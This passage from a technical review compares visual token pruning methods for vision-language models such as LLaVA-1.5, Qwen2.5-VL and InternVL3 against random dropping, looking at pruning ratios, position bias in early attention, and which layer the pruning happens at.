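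Some questions can be answered only if all the relevant patches survive. If each of four patches holds a different part of a word, keeping 192 tokens at random gives an 80% chance that at least one survives, but only about a 1.2% chance that all four do. Cho and colleagues note more generally that visual clues can be complementary, so that one is of little use without another.

The image encoder has already mixed information between patches, so a surviving neighbour may carry part of what a dropped token held. The calculation leaves out this overlap and therefore overstates the loss. When image tokens are dropped inside the language model, the text tokens also already contain some image information, though this seems to contribute little in the first few layers. Endo and colleagues identified the tokens that FastV keeps after layer 3, then ran the model again with all other image tokens removed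 before the language model. Scores fell slightly or not at all on the benchmarks they tested.

Uniform selection misses different evidence than random selection does. With a stride of 3 in both directions, LLaVA-1.5 keeps 64 tokens, exactly one in every 3-by-3 block of patches. A random draw of 64 leaves about 22 of the 64 non-overlapping 3-by-3 blocks empty. For evidence smaller than the stride, the grid's advantage shrinks or reverses. The grid misses 57% of the possible positions of a 2-by-2 object, against 62% for a random draw. It misses a line of text one patch high and four wide two times in three, slightly more often than a random draw does. A random draw's chance of missing evidence depends only on how many patches hold it, while the grid's chance also depends on the shape and alignment of those patches.

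In true average pooling with 3-by-3 windows, each patch contributes one ninth of a pooled vector, so no patch is dropped entirely. A large area of sky loses almost nothing because its tokens are nearly alike, but a digit that occupies a single patch has to remain legible after being averaged with eight neighbours that may show only background.

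## Raising the pruning ratio until the methods separate

Papers on pruning often report that selection methods perform about equally well at moderate pruning ratios and separate when they remove about 90% of the image tokens. Zhu, You and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks for the Pruned?*, explain this by redundancy, since at a moderate budget several different subsets still hold enough of the visual evidence. The chance that a random draw misses small evidence also rises steeply as the budget shrinks, which is consistent with this explanation.

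Results on LLaVA-1.5 fit the pattern, except that the gaps widen in both directions. As the pruning ratio rises, the better methods pull ahead of random dropping and FastV falls further behind it. On two newer models, DivPrune already clearly beats random dropping with two thirds of the tokens removed, and its lead hardly grows at higher ratios.

### Two ratios on LLaVA-1.5

Wen and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight benchmarks, keeping 144 and then 64 of its 576 image tokens. The table gives relative performance averaged over all eight benchmarks.

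| Method | 75% pruned | 88.9% pruned | Gap to random at 75% | Gap to random at 88.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.0% | 89.1% | – | – |
| Pooling | 96.4% | 87.6% | +1.4 | −1.5 |
| SparseVLM | 93.5% | 87.3% | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| FastV | 89.8% | 78.2% | −5.2 | −10.9 |

Neither guided method beats random dropping on average at either ratio. FastV's deficit doubles at the higher ratio, largely because of its position bias. SparseVLM's average deficit hardly changes, because large changes on individual benchmarks cancel out. It goes from 1.8 points behind random dropping to 4.7 ahead on POPE, but from 1.5 ahead to 4.6 behind on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions.

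Pooling is the only method in the table whose average gap to random dropping changes sign. At 75% pruning it beats random dropping on seven benchmarks and ties on the eighth, but at 88.9% it trails on five. Luck in the random draw is unlikely to explain this, since in the earlier example it moved the score on a 1,000-question benchmark by about 0.7 points, and averaging eight such benchmarks would reduce that to roughly 0.25. However, the two baselines may have had unequal budgets, which could explain the reversal.

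### Three ratios under one protocol

Peng and colleagues built the UniPruneBench benchmark suite to compare more methods. It combines ten datasets that cover general comprehension, mathematics, reading text in images, following instructions, science knowledge and hallucination. They ran five models from three families at pruning ratios of 66.7%, 77.8% and 88.9%, using one evaluation toolkit to keep the prompts and scoring the same for every method. Their averages are plain means of scores out of 100, so the gaps below are in points, not percentages of the unpruned score.

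The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B include two random baselines, one at layer 0 and one at layer 2, so DivPrune and FastV can each be compared with random dropping at its own layer. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B include only one random baseline, and its layer is not stated.

### LLaVA-1.5 with and without MMBench-CN

Peng and colleagues conclude that six of eight methods do worse than random dropping on LLaVA-1.5 at both 66.7% and 77.8% pruning. But in their averages, seven methods do worse at 66.7%, including MustDrop, which trails by 0.2 points. Either way, the conclusion depends heavily on one of the seven benchmarks in the average, the Chinese version of MMBench.

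The unpruned model scores 43.5 on that benchmark. With a third of the tokens kept, random dropping scores 41.6, but DivPrune scores 12.3, FastV 23.1 and DART 25.8. PruMerge, which keeps the patches that receive the most attention in the image encoder and merges other patches into them, scores 6.0. Such low scores lower a seven-benchmark average by several points.

Lost visual information cannot explain the collapse. MMBench-CN asks the MMBench questions in Chinese about the same pictures, and DivPrune selects image tokens without using the question, so the language model receives the same image tokens in both versions. Yet the model scores 60.4 in English and 12.3 in Chinese. Zhu and colleagues also tested DivPrune on the Chinese version and found no collapse, with scores of 54.8 at 128 tokens and 49.1 at 32. The pruned model may have answered in a form that Peng and colleagues' scoring did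 not accept. Whatever the cause, random dropping shows the same problem only at the highest ratio, 88.9%, where its Chinese score falls from 39.1 to 4.9 while its English score falls only from 57.8 to 52.8.

Recomputing the averages over the other six benchmarks gives these gaps to random dropping:

| Method | 66.7%, all seven | 66.7%, without CN | 77.8%, all seven | 77.8%, without CN | 88.9%, all seven | 88.9%, without CN |
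|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivPrune | −3.4 | +1.0 | −2.1 | +2.6 | +4.5 | +5.0 |
| VisPruner | −2.6 | +0.8 | −1.6 | +2.3 | +4.4 | +4.6 |
| SparseVLM | +0.4 | +0.1 | +3.1 | +2.1 | +3.1 | +1.8 |
| MustDrop | −0.2 | −0.2 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +2.2 | +1.1 |
| DART | −2.3 | −0.1 | −1.7 | +0.8 | +2.8 | +1.2 |
| PruMerge | −8.1 | −3.5 | −7.4 | −2.9 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| FastV | −4.4 | −2.0 | −4.9 | −2.7 | −5.1 | −7.2 |

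Averaged over all seven benchmarks, DivPrune seems to overtake random dropping at a pruning ratio between 77.8% and 88.9%. Without the Chinese benchmark, DivPrune leads throughout this range, and its lead grows from 1 point to 5. FastV's deficit is almost constant in the seven-benchmark averages but more than triples when the Chinese benchmark is excluded.

At 66.7% pruning, the number of methods that lose to random dropping falls from seven to five. At 77.8% it falls from six to three, and at 88.9% it stays at three. Two of the five that lose at 66.7%, DART and MustDrop, effectively tie with random dropping. The eighth method, VTW, loses by at least 17 points at every ratio, but it deletes every image token at a chosen layer instead of selecting which to keep. Only FastV and PruMerge clearly choose tokens worse than chance. Random dropping is still a strong baseline at 66.7%, where no method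 beats it by more than about 1 point.

Even the recomputed averages understate the separation, because two of the six remaining benchmarks hardly depend on the image. With VTW, the model scores about 1 on OCRBench, so it can read almost nothing in the image. It still scores 63 to 66 on ScienceQA, compared with 68.2 without pruning, and 37 to 38 on SEED-Bench-2-Plus, a multiple-choice test about images that contain text, compared with 38.8 without pruning. No selection rule can gain much on such questions. Over the other four benchmarks, DivPrune's lead is 2.1, 3.9 and 7.2 points at the three ratios, and FastV's deficit is 2.2, 3.6 and 10.8 points. The pattern is the same, but the choice of benchmarks changes the gaps by almost half.

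### Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3

On the two newer models, each comparison uses random dropping at the same layer as the guided method:

| Model | Method | Layer | 66.7% | 77.8% | 88.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DivPrune | 0 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPrune | 0 | −0.3 | −2.4 | −5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DART | 2 | +1.2 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | FastV | 2 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −5.2 |
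| InternVL3-8B | DivPrune | 0 | +4.8 | +4.7 | +3.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | GPrune | 0 | +5.7 | +3.7 | +2.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | FastV | 2 | −0.9 | +1.1 | +1.5 |

On Qwen2.5-VL, FastV and GPrune are close to random dropping at a pruning ratio of 66.7% and more than 5 points behind it at 88.9%, which fits the common summary. DivPrune and DART, however, already lead random dropping at the lowest ratio tested, and their lead barely grows as the ratio rises.

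DivPrune's +2.3 lead needs some caution because it relies on the random baseline that shares six scores with GPrune. Against the random baseline at layer 2, which does not have this problem, DivPrune leads by 3.2, 4.0 and 3.7 points, so its lead is roughly constant whichever baseline is used.

On InternVL3, the leads of DivPrune and GPrune shrink as the ratio rises. For DivPrune, most of the decline comes from MIA-Bench, which tests how well a model follows detailed instructions. Dropping image tokens often raises this score. The unpruned model gets 72.2, random dropping at 66.7% gets 80.9, and GPrune at 88.9% gets 88.7, but DivPrune happens to fall from 79.8 to 71.0 between the last two ratios. Peng and colleagues suggest that fewer image tokens give the text more weight. Because removing image tokens often improves the score, MIA-Bench is a poor test of which tokens to keep.

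Without MIA-Bench, DivPrune's lead is nearly constant, at 5.5, 4.8 and 4.6 points, but GPrune's still shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.6. GPrune's performance therefore declines relative to random dropping on both models, even though it starts far ahead on one and level on the other.

On InternVL3, FastV trails random dropping at a pruning ratio of 66.7% but beats it at 77.8%. This crossover remains when MIA-Bench is left out, with gaps of −1.1, +1.3 and +2.2. As the pruning ratio rises, the same rule at the same layer thus improves relative to random dropping on this model but collapses on the other two. Whether FastV trails at 66.7% also depends on the baseline, since it beats random dropping applied at layer 0 by 1.5 points.

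### Why the separation starts at different ratios

Unless pruning improves on the full model, a guided method can beat random dropping by only about as many points as random dropping loses. On LLaVA-1.5, with MMBench-CN excluded, random dropping loses only 0.7 points at a 66.7% pruning ratio, so even a perfect selector would score only slightly higher. At 88.9%, random dropping loses 6.0 points, and DivPrune recovers 5.0 of them.

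The newer models lose much more at the same ratios. Random dropping at layer 0 lowers Qwen2.5-VL's average by 11.8 points at 66.7% and 19.2 at 88.9%, and InternVL3's by 7.6 and 11.5. (The InternVL3 drops are measured from an unpruned average of 72.2, the mean of the nine scores Peng and colleagues list; they print the average as 70.0.) Guided selection could therefore help even at the lowest ratio. A ratio of 66.7% is moderate for LLaVA-1.5 on these benchmarks but severe for Qwen2.5-VL.

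The loss from random dropping limits how far a guided method can lead, but how much of that loss the method recovers depends on how well it selects tokens. On Qwen2.5-VL, DivPrune recovers about a fifth of the loss at a 66.7% pruning ratio and about a seventh at 88.9%, while FastV recovers none.

Another experiment on InternVL3 supports the idea that the share of image tokens remaining matters more than the ratio of any single drop. Peng and colleagues removed 66.7% of the tokens before the language model and then 66.7% of the rest after layer 2, which leaves 11.1%. When the first drop was random, using FastV for the second beat a second random drop by 2.5 points. FastV's advantage was 2.2 points when the first drop used DivPrune and 0.3 when it used GPrune. Applied at the same 66.7% ratio to the full set of tokens, FastV trailed random dropping by 0.9 points, so its token scores were useful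 only after most of the tokens had already been removed.

All of these token drops happen before the language model or in its first layers. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* reports results at two pruning ratios for the deep layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and no method beat random dropping at either.

### Agreement among the guided methods

The common summary holds up better for comparisons among guided methods. Zhu and colleagues test six methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B at 128, 64 and 32 tokens, including their own, CoverPruner, which chooses tokens so that each discarded one has a close match among those kept. Relative performance ranges from 95.2% to 98.4% with 128 tokens, from 90.8% to 96.4% with 64, and from 84.5% to 93.7% with 32, so the spread grows from 3.2 points to 5.6 and then 9.2. Without CoverPruner, which its designers had an incentive to tune well, the spread still grows from 1.4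 points to 6.1.

The spread at 128 tokens is narrow only because it leaves out the weaker methods, which have no results at 32 tokens. With 128 tokens, FastV is already down to 91.7%, and ToMe, an older method that merges similar tokens, is at 80.0%.

The gap between methods also widens with heavier pruning on LLaVA-NeXT, a model with more image tokens. In *Prune Redundancy, Preserve Essence*, Fang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) group similar image tokens and keep representatives of each group. They compare this method with VisionZip, which keeps the patches with the most encoder attention and merges the others. Their method leads by 0.9 points with 22.2% of tokens kept, 1.5 with 11.1% and 2.5 with 5.6%.

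*When Text Matters* (2026) reports much larger differences, and at lower pruning ratios. Averaged over three models, its method beats the strongest competing results by 4 to 11 points at 70% pruning and by 19 to 20 points at 90%. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it retains 90.65% of the unpruned performance at 90% pruning, while every competitor retains less than 70%. The margins may be this wide partly because the competing methods adapt badly to a newer model. Without a random baseline, it is hard to tell whether the new method is unusually good or the others are doing worse than random dropping.

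*How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (2026) finds that attention-based and diversity-based selection reach broadly comparable accuracy, though the tokens they keep overlap little. This supports Zhu and colleagues' explanation that many subsets are good enough. The paper also finds that the overlap shrinks at tighter budgets, but it would shrink even if the methods disagreed no more than before. For example, two independent random draws share, on average, a third of their choices when each keeps a third of the tokens, and a ninth when each keeps a ninth.

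### Beyond 90%

Several papers from 2026 test keeping less than 10% of the tokens, but few report random or uniform selection at that level. Cho and colleagues include uniform selection in their tests of Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma 4 at keep ratios up to 30%. They compare their baselines with subsets that a long offline search found for each image. The baselines get closer to the searched subsets as the budget grows but still trail them at 30%. This again suggests larger differences at higher pruning ratios, though the comparison is with searched subsets rather than random selection.

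When LLaVA-1.5 keeps 32 image tokens, a pruning ratio of 94.4%, the guided methods perform very differently. *SinkPruner* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that FastV falls from 74.1% of the unpruned model's performance with 64 tokens to 57.5% with 32, SparseVLM from 85.4% to 74.9%, and VisionZip from 93.2% to 85.2%. The paper's own method falls only from 96.5% to 91.2%. It sets aside the 1% of tokens with the largest vectors, which tend to come from plain background but attract the most attention in the image encoder. Neither *SinkPruner*'s main comparison at 32 tokens nor Zhu and colleagues' includes random dropping.

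A rough comparison is still possible, because Wen and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues list identical unpruned scores on six benchmarks: GQA, ScienceQA, TextVQA, POPE and both versions of MMBench. Averaging those six scores puts the random results from the first paper beside the guided results from the second:

| Selection | Tokens kept | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 576 | 66.4 |
| Random | 144 | 62.4 |
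| Random | 64 | 57.9 |
| DivPrune | 64 | 63.0 |
| CoverPruner | 32 | 62.4 |
| DivPrune | 32 | 60.8 |
| DART | 32 | 58.7 |
| PruMerge | 32 | 56.5 |

With 64 tokens, DivPrune leads random dropping by 5.1 points, close to the 5.0 that Peng and colleagues' results give without MMBench-CN. With 32 tokens, it still scores almost 3 points more than random dropping with 64. Random dropping should not improve when it keeps fewer tokens, so DivPrune's lead at 32 is probably at least that large. CoverPruner with 32 tokens matches random dropping with 144. DART with 32 tokens beats random dropping with 64 by less than a point, so its lead at 32 is uncertain. For PruMerge, this comparison gives no useful lower bound.

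These figures come from separate experiments, so differences of a point mean little. Much of the advantage also comes from POPE. Without it, DivPrune at 32 tokens leads random dropping at 64 by 1.2 points, and CoverPruner at 32 trails random dropping at 144 by about 1 point.

When only 5% of image tokens are kept, an unguided method does better than most guided ones. In *Glance, then Select*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on fourteen benchmarks, giving every selector the same number of tokens per image. The model retained 72.7% of its unpruned performance when they shrank each image to fit that limit. It retained 71.3% with DivPrune and between 52.9% and 67.0% with the six other methods that need no training.

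Shrinking the picture is more like pooling than random dropping, since every part of the image still contributes to some token, only with less detail. It also reduces the image encoder's work, which ordinary pruning does not. The result on Qwen3.5 shows that seven published selectors fail to beat a baseline that makes no selection. It does not show how random dropping would rank at 95%, because pooling lost its lead over random dropping on LLaVA-1.5 at 88.9%.

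Selection can still work at this ratio if it uses the question well. The same paper adds a small scoring network to DivPrune, trained on boxes that mark where the answers are. With the rest of the model unchanged, this raises retained performance from 71.3% to 82.0% and the TextVQA score from 49.2 to 70.2. In a version of the model trained for the 5% budget, the new selector keeps at least one token from the region containing the answer for 99.1% of TextVQA questions, compared with 80.2% for DivPrune. A random draw of 5% of the tokens would miss a ten-token region entirely about 60% of the time.

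The paper also includes one direct test of random choice, but for regions rather than individual tokens. For large images, its full system encodes a low-resolution version, re-encodes a quarter of the regions in full detail, and then uses a guided rule to select the final 5% of tokens. Choosing those regions at random instead of with the trained scorer lowers the score by 2.0 points on both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B. Choosing them for diversity lowers it by 1.0 point on Qwen3.5 and 2.1 on Gemma 4, so on Gemma 4 diversity is no better than random choice. The differences are largest on V\*, which has questions about small objects in large pictures. There, Qwen3.5 scores 82.7 with the trained scorer, 77.5 with diversity and 73.8 with random regions.

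## Choosing between a drop before the language model and one after its first layers

Moving the insertion layer changes how long an image token can pass information to the text before pruning removes it, and the quality of the scores that a guided method can use.

Random dropping uses no scores, so running it at two different layers isolates the effect of where tokens are dropped. To isolate the effect of where the scores come from, researchers can take scores from different layers but always drop the tokens at the same one.

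### Random dropping at layer 0 and after layer 2

Peng and colleagues ran random dropping at both layers on two models. These are their average scores out of 100:

| Model | Layer of the random drop | 66.7% pruned | 77.8% pruned | 88.9% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 60.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 2 | 67.1 | 63.9 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 | 57.5 | 54.7 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2 | 56.6 | 53.7 | 49.2 |

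On InternVL3, dropping image tokens after the first two layers instead of before the language model raises the score by 2.4 points at the lowest pruning ratio, but not at the highest. On Qwen2.5-VL, the later drop lowers the score by about 1 point at every ratio.

One benchmark distorts the result for each model. For InternVL3 it is MIA-Bench, an instruction-following test on which dropping tokens often raises the score. Without it, the later drop leads by 3.5, 1.6 and 0.6 points at the three pruning ratios. For Qwen2.5-VL it is MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about figures. Random dropping at layer 0 scores between 45 and 46 on MathVista at all three ratios, while random dropping after layer 2 falls from 41.0 to 31.9. Similarly, the guided methods that prune at layer 0, DivPrune and GPrune, stay between 47 and 49, while those that prune after layer 2, FastV and DART, lose 9 or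 10 points.

A score that hardly changes whether a third or a ninth of the tokens remain is a poor measure of lost visual information. The clean split by layer suggests that the test setup differed between the two groups. Without MathVista, layer 0 leads by half a point at 66.7% pruning and a quarter of a point at 77.8%, and layer 2 leads by half a point at 88.9%. The choice between the two layers therefore makes no clear difference to random dropping on Qwen2.5-VL.

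These comparisons probably match the final number of tokens, which favours the later drop. Both language models have 28 layers. With a third of the tokens kept, dropping after layer 2 means processing 14% more visual tokens per layer on average than dropping at layer 0. With a ninth kept, the difference is 57%. To match the averages, random dropping after layer 2 would have to keep about 28% of the tokens instead of 33%, or about 4% instead of 11%. Interpolating between the InternVL3 scores gives roughly 65.6 at 28%, still about a point above the 64.7 for layer 0. At the highest pruning ratio, where the two now tie, the later drop would almost certainly score lower.

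Despite the extra computation, the later drop did not take longer to run. On the whole MME benchmark, InternVL3 took 491 seconds with random dropping at layer 0 and 481 seconds with random dropping after layer 2.

The two random baselines also help explain DivPrune's lead over FastV, which comes from how it chooses tokens rather than where it drops them. On InternVL3 at 66.7%, DivPrune leads by 3.3 points, even though random dropping scores 2.4 points higher at the later layer, where FastV prunes. Better selection must therefore account for about 5.7 points. Peng and colleagues conclude from such results that pruning on the vision side works better than pruning inside the language model, but here the earlier position reduces DivPrune's lead.

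### Why early attention favours the bottom of the image

FastV's scores are poor in the early layers largely because of rotary position encoding, which rotates each pair of numbers in a query or key at its own speed. For two tokens Δ positions apart, the dot product becomes

q · k = Σᵢ aᵢ cos(θᵢ Δ + φᵢ)

where θᵢ is the speed of pair i, aᵢ is the product of the pair's lengths in the query and the key, and φᵢ is the angle between them before rotation. If the query and key are well aligned, every φᵢ is near zero and all the terms are positive at a short distance. As the distance grows, the fast pairs fall out of step and begin to cancel, so the sum tends to shrink.

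In LLaVA-1.5, each image patch is 24 positions farther from the question than the patch directly below it. Two patches with identical content can therefore receive different scores just because one is higher in the image.

Wen and colleagues found that, on 8,910 examples from POPE, tokens near the end of the visual sequence received much more attention than the rest and FastV kept them far more often. Endo and colleagues found the same on a model that pairs the image encoder SigLIP with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. When FastV removed 75% of the tokens after layer 3, the average kept token was 80.7% of the way down the image. The average would be 50% for an even spread and 87.5% if only the bottom quarter were kept, so FastV's selection was not far from cropping the image to its bottom quarter.

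The bias weakened when Endo and colleagues pruned after layers 8, 16 and 24. They suggest that shallow layers in language models attend mostly to nearby tokens, so distance matters most there.

The position bias also depends on which tokens supply the attention. *LearnPruner* (Takezoe, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared attention from text tokens with attention from other visual tokens on 1,000 image-question pairs. Both rose towards the end of the sequence. Attention from visual tokens rose much more steeply and did so in every example, while attention from text varied widely between examples. A score averaged over all tokens, as in the original description of FastV, therefore has a stronger bias than one taken from the text alone.

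### Forcing the kept tokens to spread out

Wen and colleagues tested whether position bias explains FastV's losses by changing only its selection step. Window FastV divides the image into local windows and keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens in each, which guarantees coverage of the whole picture. Reverse FastV keeps the tokens with the lowest scores. The table gives relative performance for LLaVA-1.5-7B over eight benchmarks:

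| Selection | 75% pruned | 88.9% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Window FastV | 93.2% | 87.2% |
| FastV | 89.8% | 78.2% |
| Reverse FastV | 70.8% | 61.8% |

Spreading the tokens out recovers 3.4 points at the lower pruning ratio and 9.0 at the higher one, which is most of the gap between FastV and random dropping. Reverse FastV does far worse than random dropping, so FastV's scores carry some information about which tokens matter.

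How much information the lowest-scoring tokens carry is harder to judge. Because of the position bias, they probably come mostly from the top of the image, where photographs often show sky, walls or ceilings. Some of Reverse FastV's loss may come from this location alone. A control that kept the top rows regardless of score would show whether it does, but Wen and colleagues do not include one.

Window FastV removes most of this confusion but still doesn't beat random dropping on average. Within a small window, picking the token with the most attention seems about as good as picking one at random. At 88.9%, the Chinese version of MMBench accounts for much of the remaining gap. Without it, Window FastV trails random dropping by only half a point, and on POPE it leads at both ratios. Attention after layer 2 can identify some tokens that are safe to drop, but it doesn't identify the best ones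 reliably.

Forcing the kept tokens to spread across the image also hurts performance when the evidence is concentrated in one place. On TextVQA at 75% pruning, plain FastV scores 53.6, ahead of random dropping at 51.7 and Window FastV at 50.8. Window FastV's fixed quota for each window prevents it from keeping most of the tokens on a single sign.

### Removing the position encoding from the score

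Endo and colleagues corrected the bias by ranking tokens by attention from the last text token, as before, but computing that attention without the rotary encoding. The model still uses position encoding everywhere else, and the kept tokens retain their original positions. The extra calculation happens once per drop, so the rest of the model can keep using FlashAttention.

They compared this score with three others at a pruning ratio of about 75%. One is evenly spaced selection, with a stride of 2. Another, a density rule, favours tokens that have many close neighbours among the visual vectors but lie far from other such tokens. The last combines the corrected attention score with a sparse, evenly spaced grid. The question-answering column averages TextVQA, GQA, VizWiz and the general benchmark VQAv2, and the localization column averages four tests of finding a described object:

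| Selection rule | Questions, after layer 3 | Questions, after layer 8 | Localization, after layer 3 | Localization, after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 54.8 | 59.8 | 5.9 | 23.3 |
| Attention without position encoding | 59.0 | 61.4 | 16.7 | 27.3 |
| Density | 58.4 | 58.6 | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Evenly spaced | 59.0 | 59.3 | 28.0 | 30.3 |
| Combination | 61.2 | 62.7 | 27.2 | 35.6 |
| Unpruned | 64.1 | 64.1 | 53.2 | 53.2 |

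Removing the position encoding helps much more after layer 3 than after layer 8, as expected if the bias fades with depth. After layer 3, the corrected score still only matches even spacing on questions and remains well behind it on localization, so position bias is not the only weakness of early attention.

For this model, the better selection method also depends on the layer after which tokens are dropped. On TextVQA, ordinary attention scores 31.8 after layer 3, compared with 41.4 for an evenly spaced grid. After layer 8, attention scores higher, at 45.0 compared with 42.2. On localization, it still scores lower than even spacing after layer 8.

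Better attention scores account for nearly all of this improvement. Even spacing keeps the same patches at any layer, so its gain from moving the drop from layer 3 to layer 8 comes from the other tokens staying longer. That gain is 0.3 points on questions and 2.3 on localization, compared with 5.0 and 17.4 for ordinary attention.

Endo and colleagues confirmed this with a second test on localization. They recorded which tokens the corrected score selected after each layer, then reran the model with only those tokens from layer 0. The average was 17.7 with the selection from layer 3 and 28.3 with the selection from layer 8, both about a point higher than when the discarded tokens were present for the first few layers. The selection from layer 8 was therefore better, and the discarded tokens contributed nothing measurable before they were dropped.

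In the table, the combination keeps about 33% of the tokens while the other rules keep 25% to 27%, so part of its lead may come from keeping more tokens. The crossover depends on the image encoder. When Endo and colleagues repeated the comparison after layer 3 with a second encoder, DINOv2, added to SigLIP, the corrected score already beat even spacing on questions, 60.1 to 58.3, and nearly matched it on localization.

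The full method, FEATHER, applies the combination after layer 8, then prunes much more heavily after layer 16 using the corrected attention score alone, leaving only 3.3% of the visual tokens for the second half of the model. FEATHER saves 64% of the operations spent on visual tokens and scores 61.9 on questions and 39.3 on localization. PyramidDrop, which prunes after layers 8, 16 and 24 with ordinary attention, saves 65% and scores 60.8 and 28.9.

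VisionZip and FasterVLM, which prune at layer 0 by encoder attention, score 61.1 and 60.9 on ordinary questions with a saving of 65%. FEATHER, which waits for better attention inside the language model, scores less than a point higher with about the same saving. On localization, VisionZip and FasterVLM both score below 9, which Endo and colleagues attribute to renumbered positions. Shuffling the positions of the unpruned model's visual tokens similarly lowers its localization score from 53.2 to 8.0.

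### Where attention becomes useful

Several papers from 2026 examine which layers of the language model have the most useful attention from the question to the image. They agree that these are the middle layers, but differ on which are best.

*When Text Matters* measures this by masking. The experiment uses 300 images from each of four benchmarks, with two questions per image:

1. Divide the image's visual tokens into eight regions.
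2. Mask one region at a time in every layer, and record how much less likely the model becomes to produce the correct answer. A large drop means that the region matters for this question.
3. At each layer, rank the regions by the attention they receive from the text, and correlate this ranking with the importance found in step 2.
4. Repeat step 3 with the attention from the other question about the same image.

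The fourth step separates attention that responds to the question from attention that always goes to prominent objects. Both the correlation and the matching question's advantage are weak in the early layers and much stronger in the middle layers. The advantage peaks at layer 22 of 36.

The best layer for dropping tokens comes slightly earlier. At 80% pruning and the same average token budget, relative performance across three models is 84.9% when the text-guided drop comes after layer 9, 92.8% after layer 18, 91.8% after layer 22 and 90.7% after layer 27. A later drop has to keep fewer tokens to stay within the budget, which outweighs the small improvement in the scores after layer 18.

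Takezoe and colleagues changed which layer supplied the scores but kept the drop in the same place. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B once to record the attention at every layer, then ran it again and removed 90% of the visual tokens after layer 2 according to one layer's scores. The model retained over 95% of its performance when the scores came from the text's attention at layer 8 or the middle layers after it. Scores from shallower or much deeper layers gave worse results. Since only the scores changed, the improvement must come from them.

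Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Predict Middle-Layer Attention in MLLMs for Visual Token Pruning* that the best layer also varies with the question. They built 500 pairs of questions in which the two questions refer to different objects in the same image. In their illustrated example, the 128 tokens with the most attention were still similar for both questions at layer 7, but at layer 14 they were on the object each question referred to. Across all 1,000 questions, layer 14 was the best fixed choice, yet it was the best layer for only 22.8% of them.

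This variation has little effect on benchmark scores. For each question, Sun and colleagues compare the attention it produces with the attention produced by "What is shown in this image?" and choose the layer where the two differ most. With 11.1% of tokens kept, choosing the layer this way beats the best fixed layer by only 0.75 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.99 on LLaVA-NeXT.

| Source | Language model | Layers that work best |
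|---|---|---|
| *When Text Matters* | 36 layers (Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5) | 18, at an equal average budget |
| Takezoe and colleagues | 32 layers (LLaVA-1.5) | 12 to 16, nearly tied |
| Sun and colleagues | 32 layers (LLaVA-1.5) | 11, 14 and 24, nearly tied as training targets |
| Endo and colleagues | 32 layers (Llama 2) | 16 and 24, with little loss at 75% pruning |

The three 2026 papers show that attention-based selection improves towards the middle layers, but none of them compares its middle-layer scores with random dropping at the same layer.

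### Dropping tokens in two stages

A single drop in the middle layers comes too late to save much computation, since half the layers have already processed every token. Most methods that use middle-layer attention therefore drop some tokens at layer 0 without using the question, then drop more in the middle layers based on the question.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Collapses*, describe one such method, STS. Its first stage treats the visual tokens as particles that repel each other. Starting from one token, it repeatedly adds the candidate v with the lowest potential

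U(v) = Σ 1 / (d(v, s) + ε)

where the sum runs over the tokens s already selected, d is the squared distance between two vectors and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. DivPrune considers only the nearest selected token, whereas this sum takes all of them into account. The second stage keeps the third of the remaining tokens that receive the most attention from the last text token, at layer 16 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 14 in Qwen2.5-VL.

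To average 32 image tokens across the layers of LLaVA-1.5, STS keeps 48 at layer 0 and 16 after layer 16. At this budget, pruning only at layer 0 scores 82.0 on POPE and 54.0 on TextVQA, while pruning at both stages scores 85.4 and 55.4. Overall, STS retains 99.4% of the unpruned performance with an average of 128 tokens, 98.0% with 64 and 96.0% with 32.

LearnPruner replaces the first stage with a small trained network and makes its second cut at layer 12. With an average of 64 tokens, the network alone retains 96.1% of LLaVA-1.5's performance, and adding the second stage raises this to 96.9%. The exact layer matters little, since performance stayed between 96.2% and 96.9% when Takezoe and colleagues moved the second cut from layer 8 to layer 16 at the same average budget.

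The choice of rule at layer 0 matters more in this case. Ranking by class-token attention alone retains 94.6%, so the trained network adds 1.5 points and the second stage adds 0.8. Class-token attention is not a strong rule. Takezoe and colleagues used a segmentation tool to separate objects from background and found that drawing tokens at random from the objects did about as well as taking the tokens with the most class-token attention from the whole image.

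The second stage helps much more on questions about small details. The method in *When Text Matters* ranks tokens by encoder attention at layer 0, keeps some extra candidates until the middle layer, and then makes the final choice by attention from the text. An ablation matches the method's token count at every layer but makes the final choice by encoder attention. At 80% pruning, using text attention adds 9 to 18 points of relative performance on InfoVQA (questions about infographics) and 5 to 13 on ChartQA (questions about charts), but only 0.1 to 3.8 on MMStar, a general reasoning benchmark. In the first layer, however, text attention does worse than encoder attention on all three models.

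The headline comparison overstates the method's overall lead because it matches final token counts for most competitors. At the 90% setting, the method keeps 28% of the tokens for the first half of the model and 10% for the second, an average of 19%. A method that prunes to 10% at layer 0 keeps about half as many on average. It is fairer to compare the method's 90% results with its competitors' 80% results, where a drop at layer 0 leaves an average of 20%. Its lead over the best competitor is then 3.8 points on Qwen3-VL-4B, 9.2 on Qwen3-VL-8B and 1.9 on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. The average lead falls from 16.8 points to 5.0, which is still substantial.

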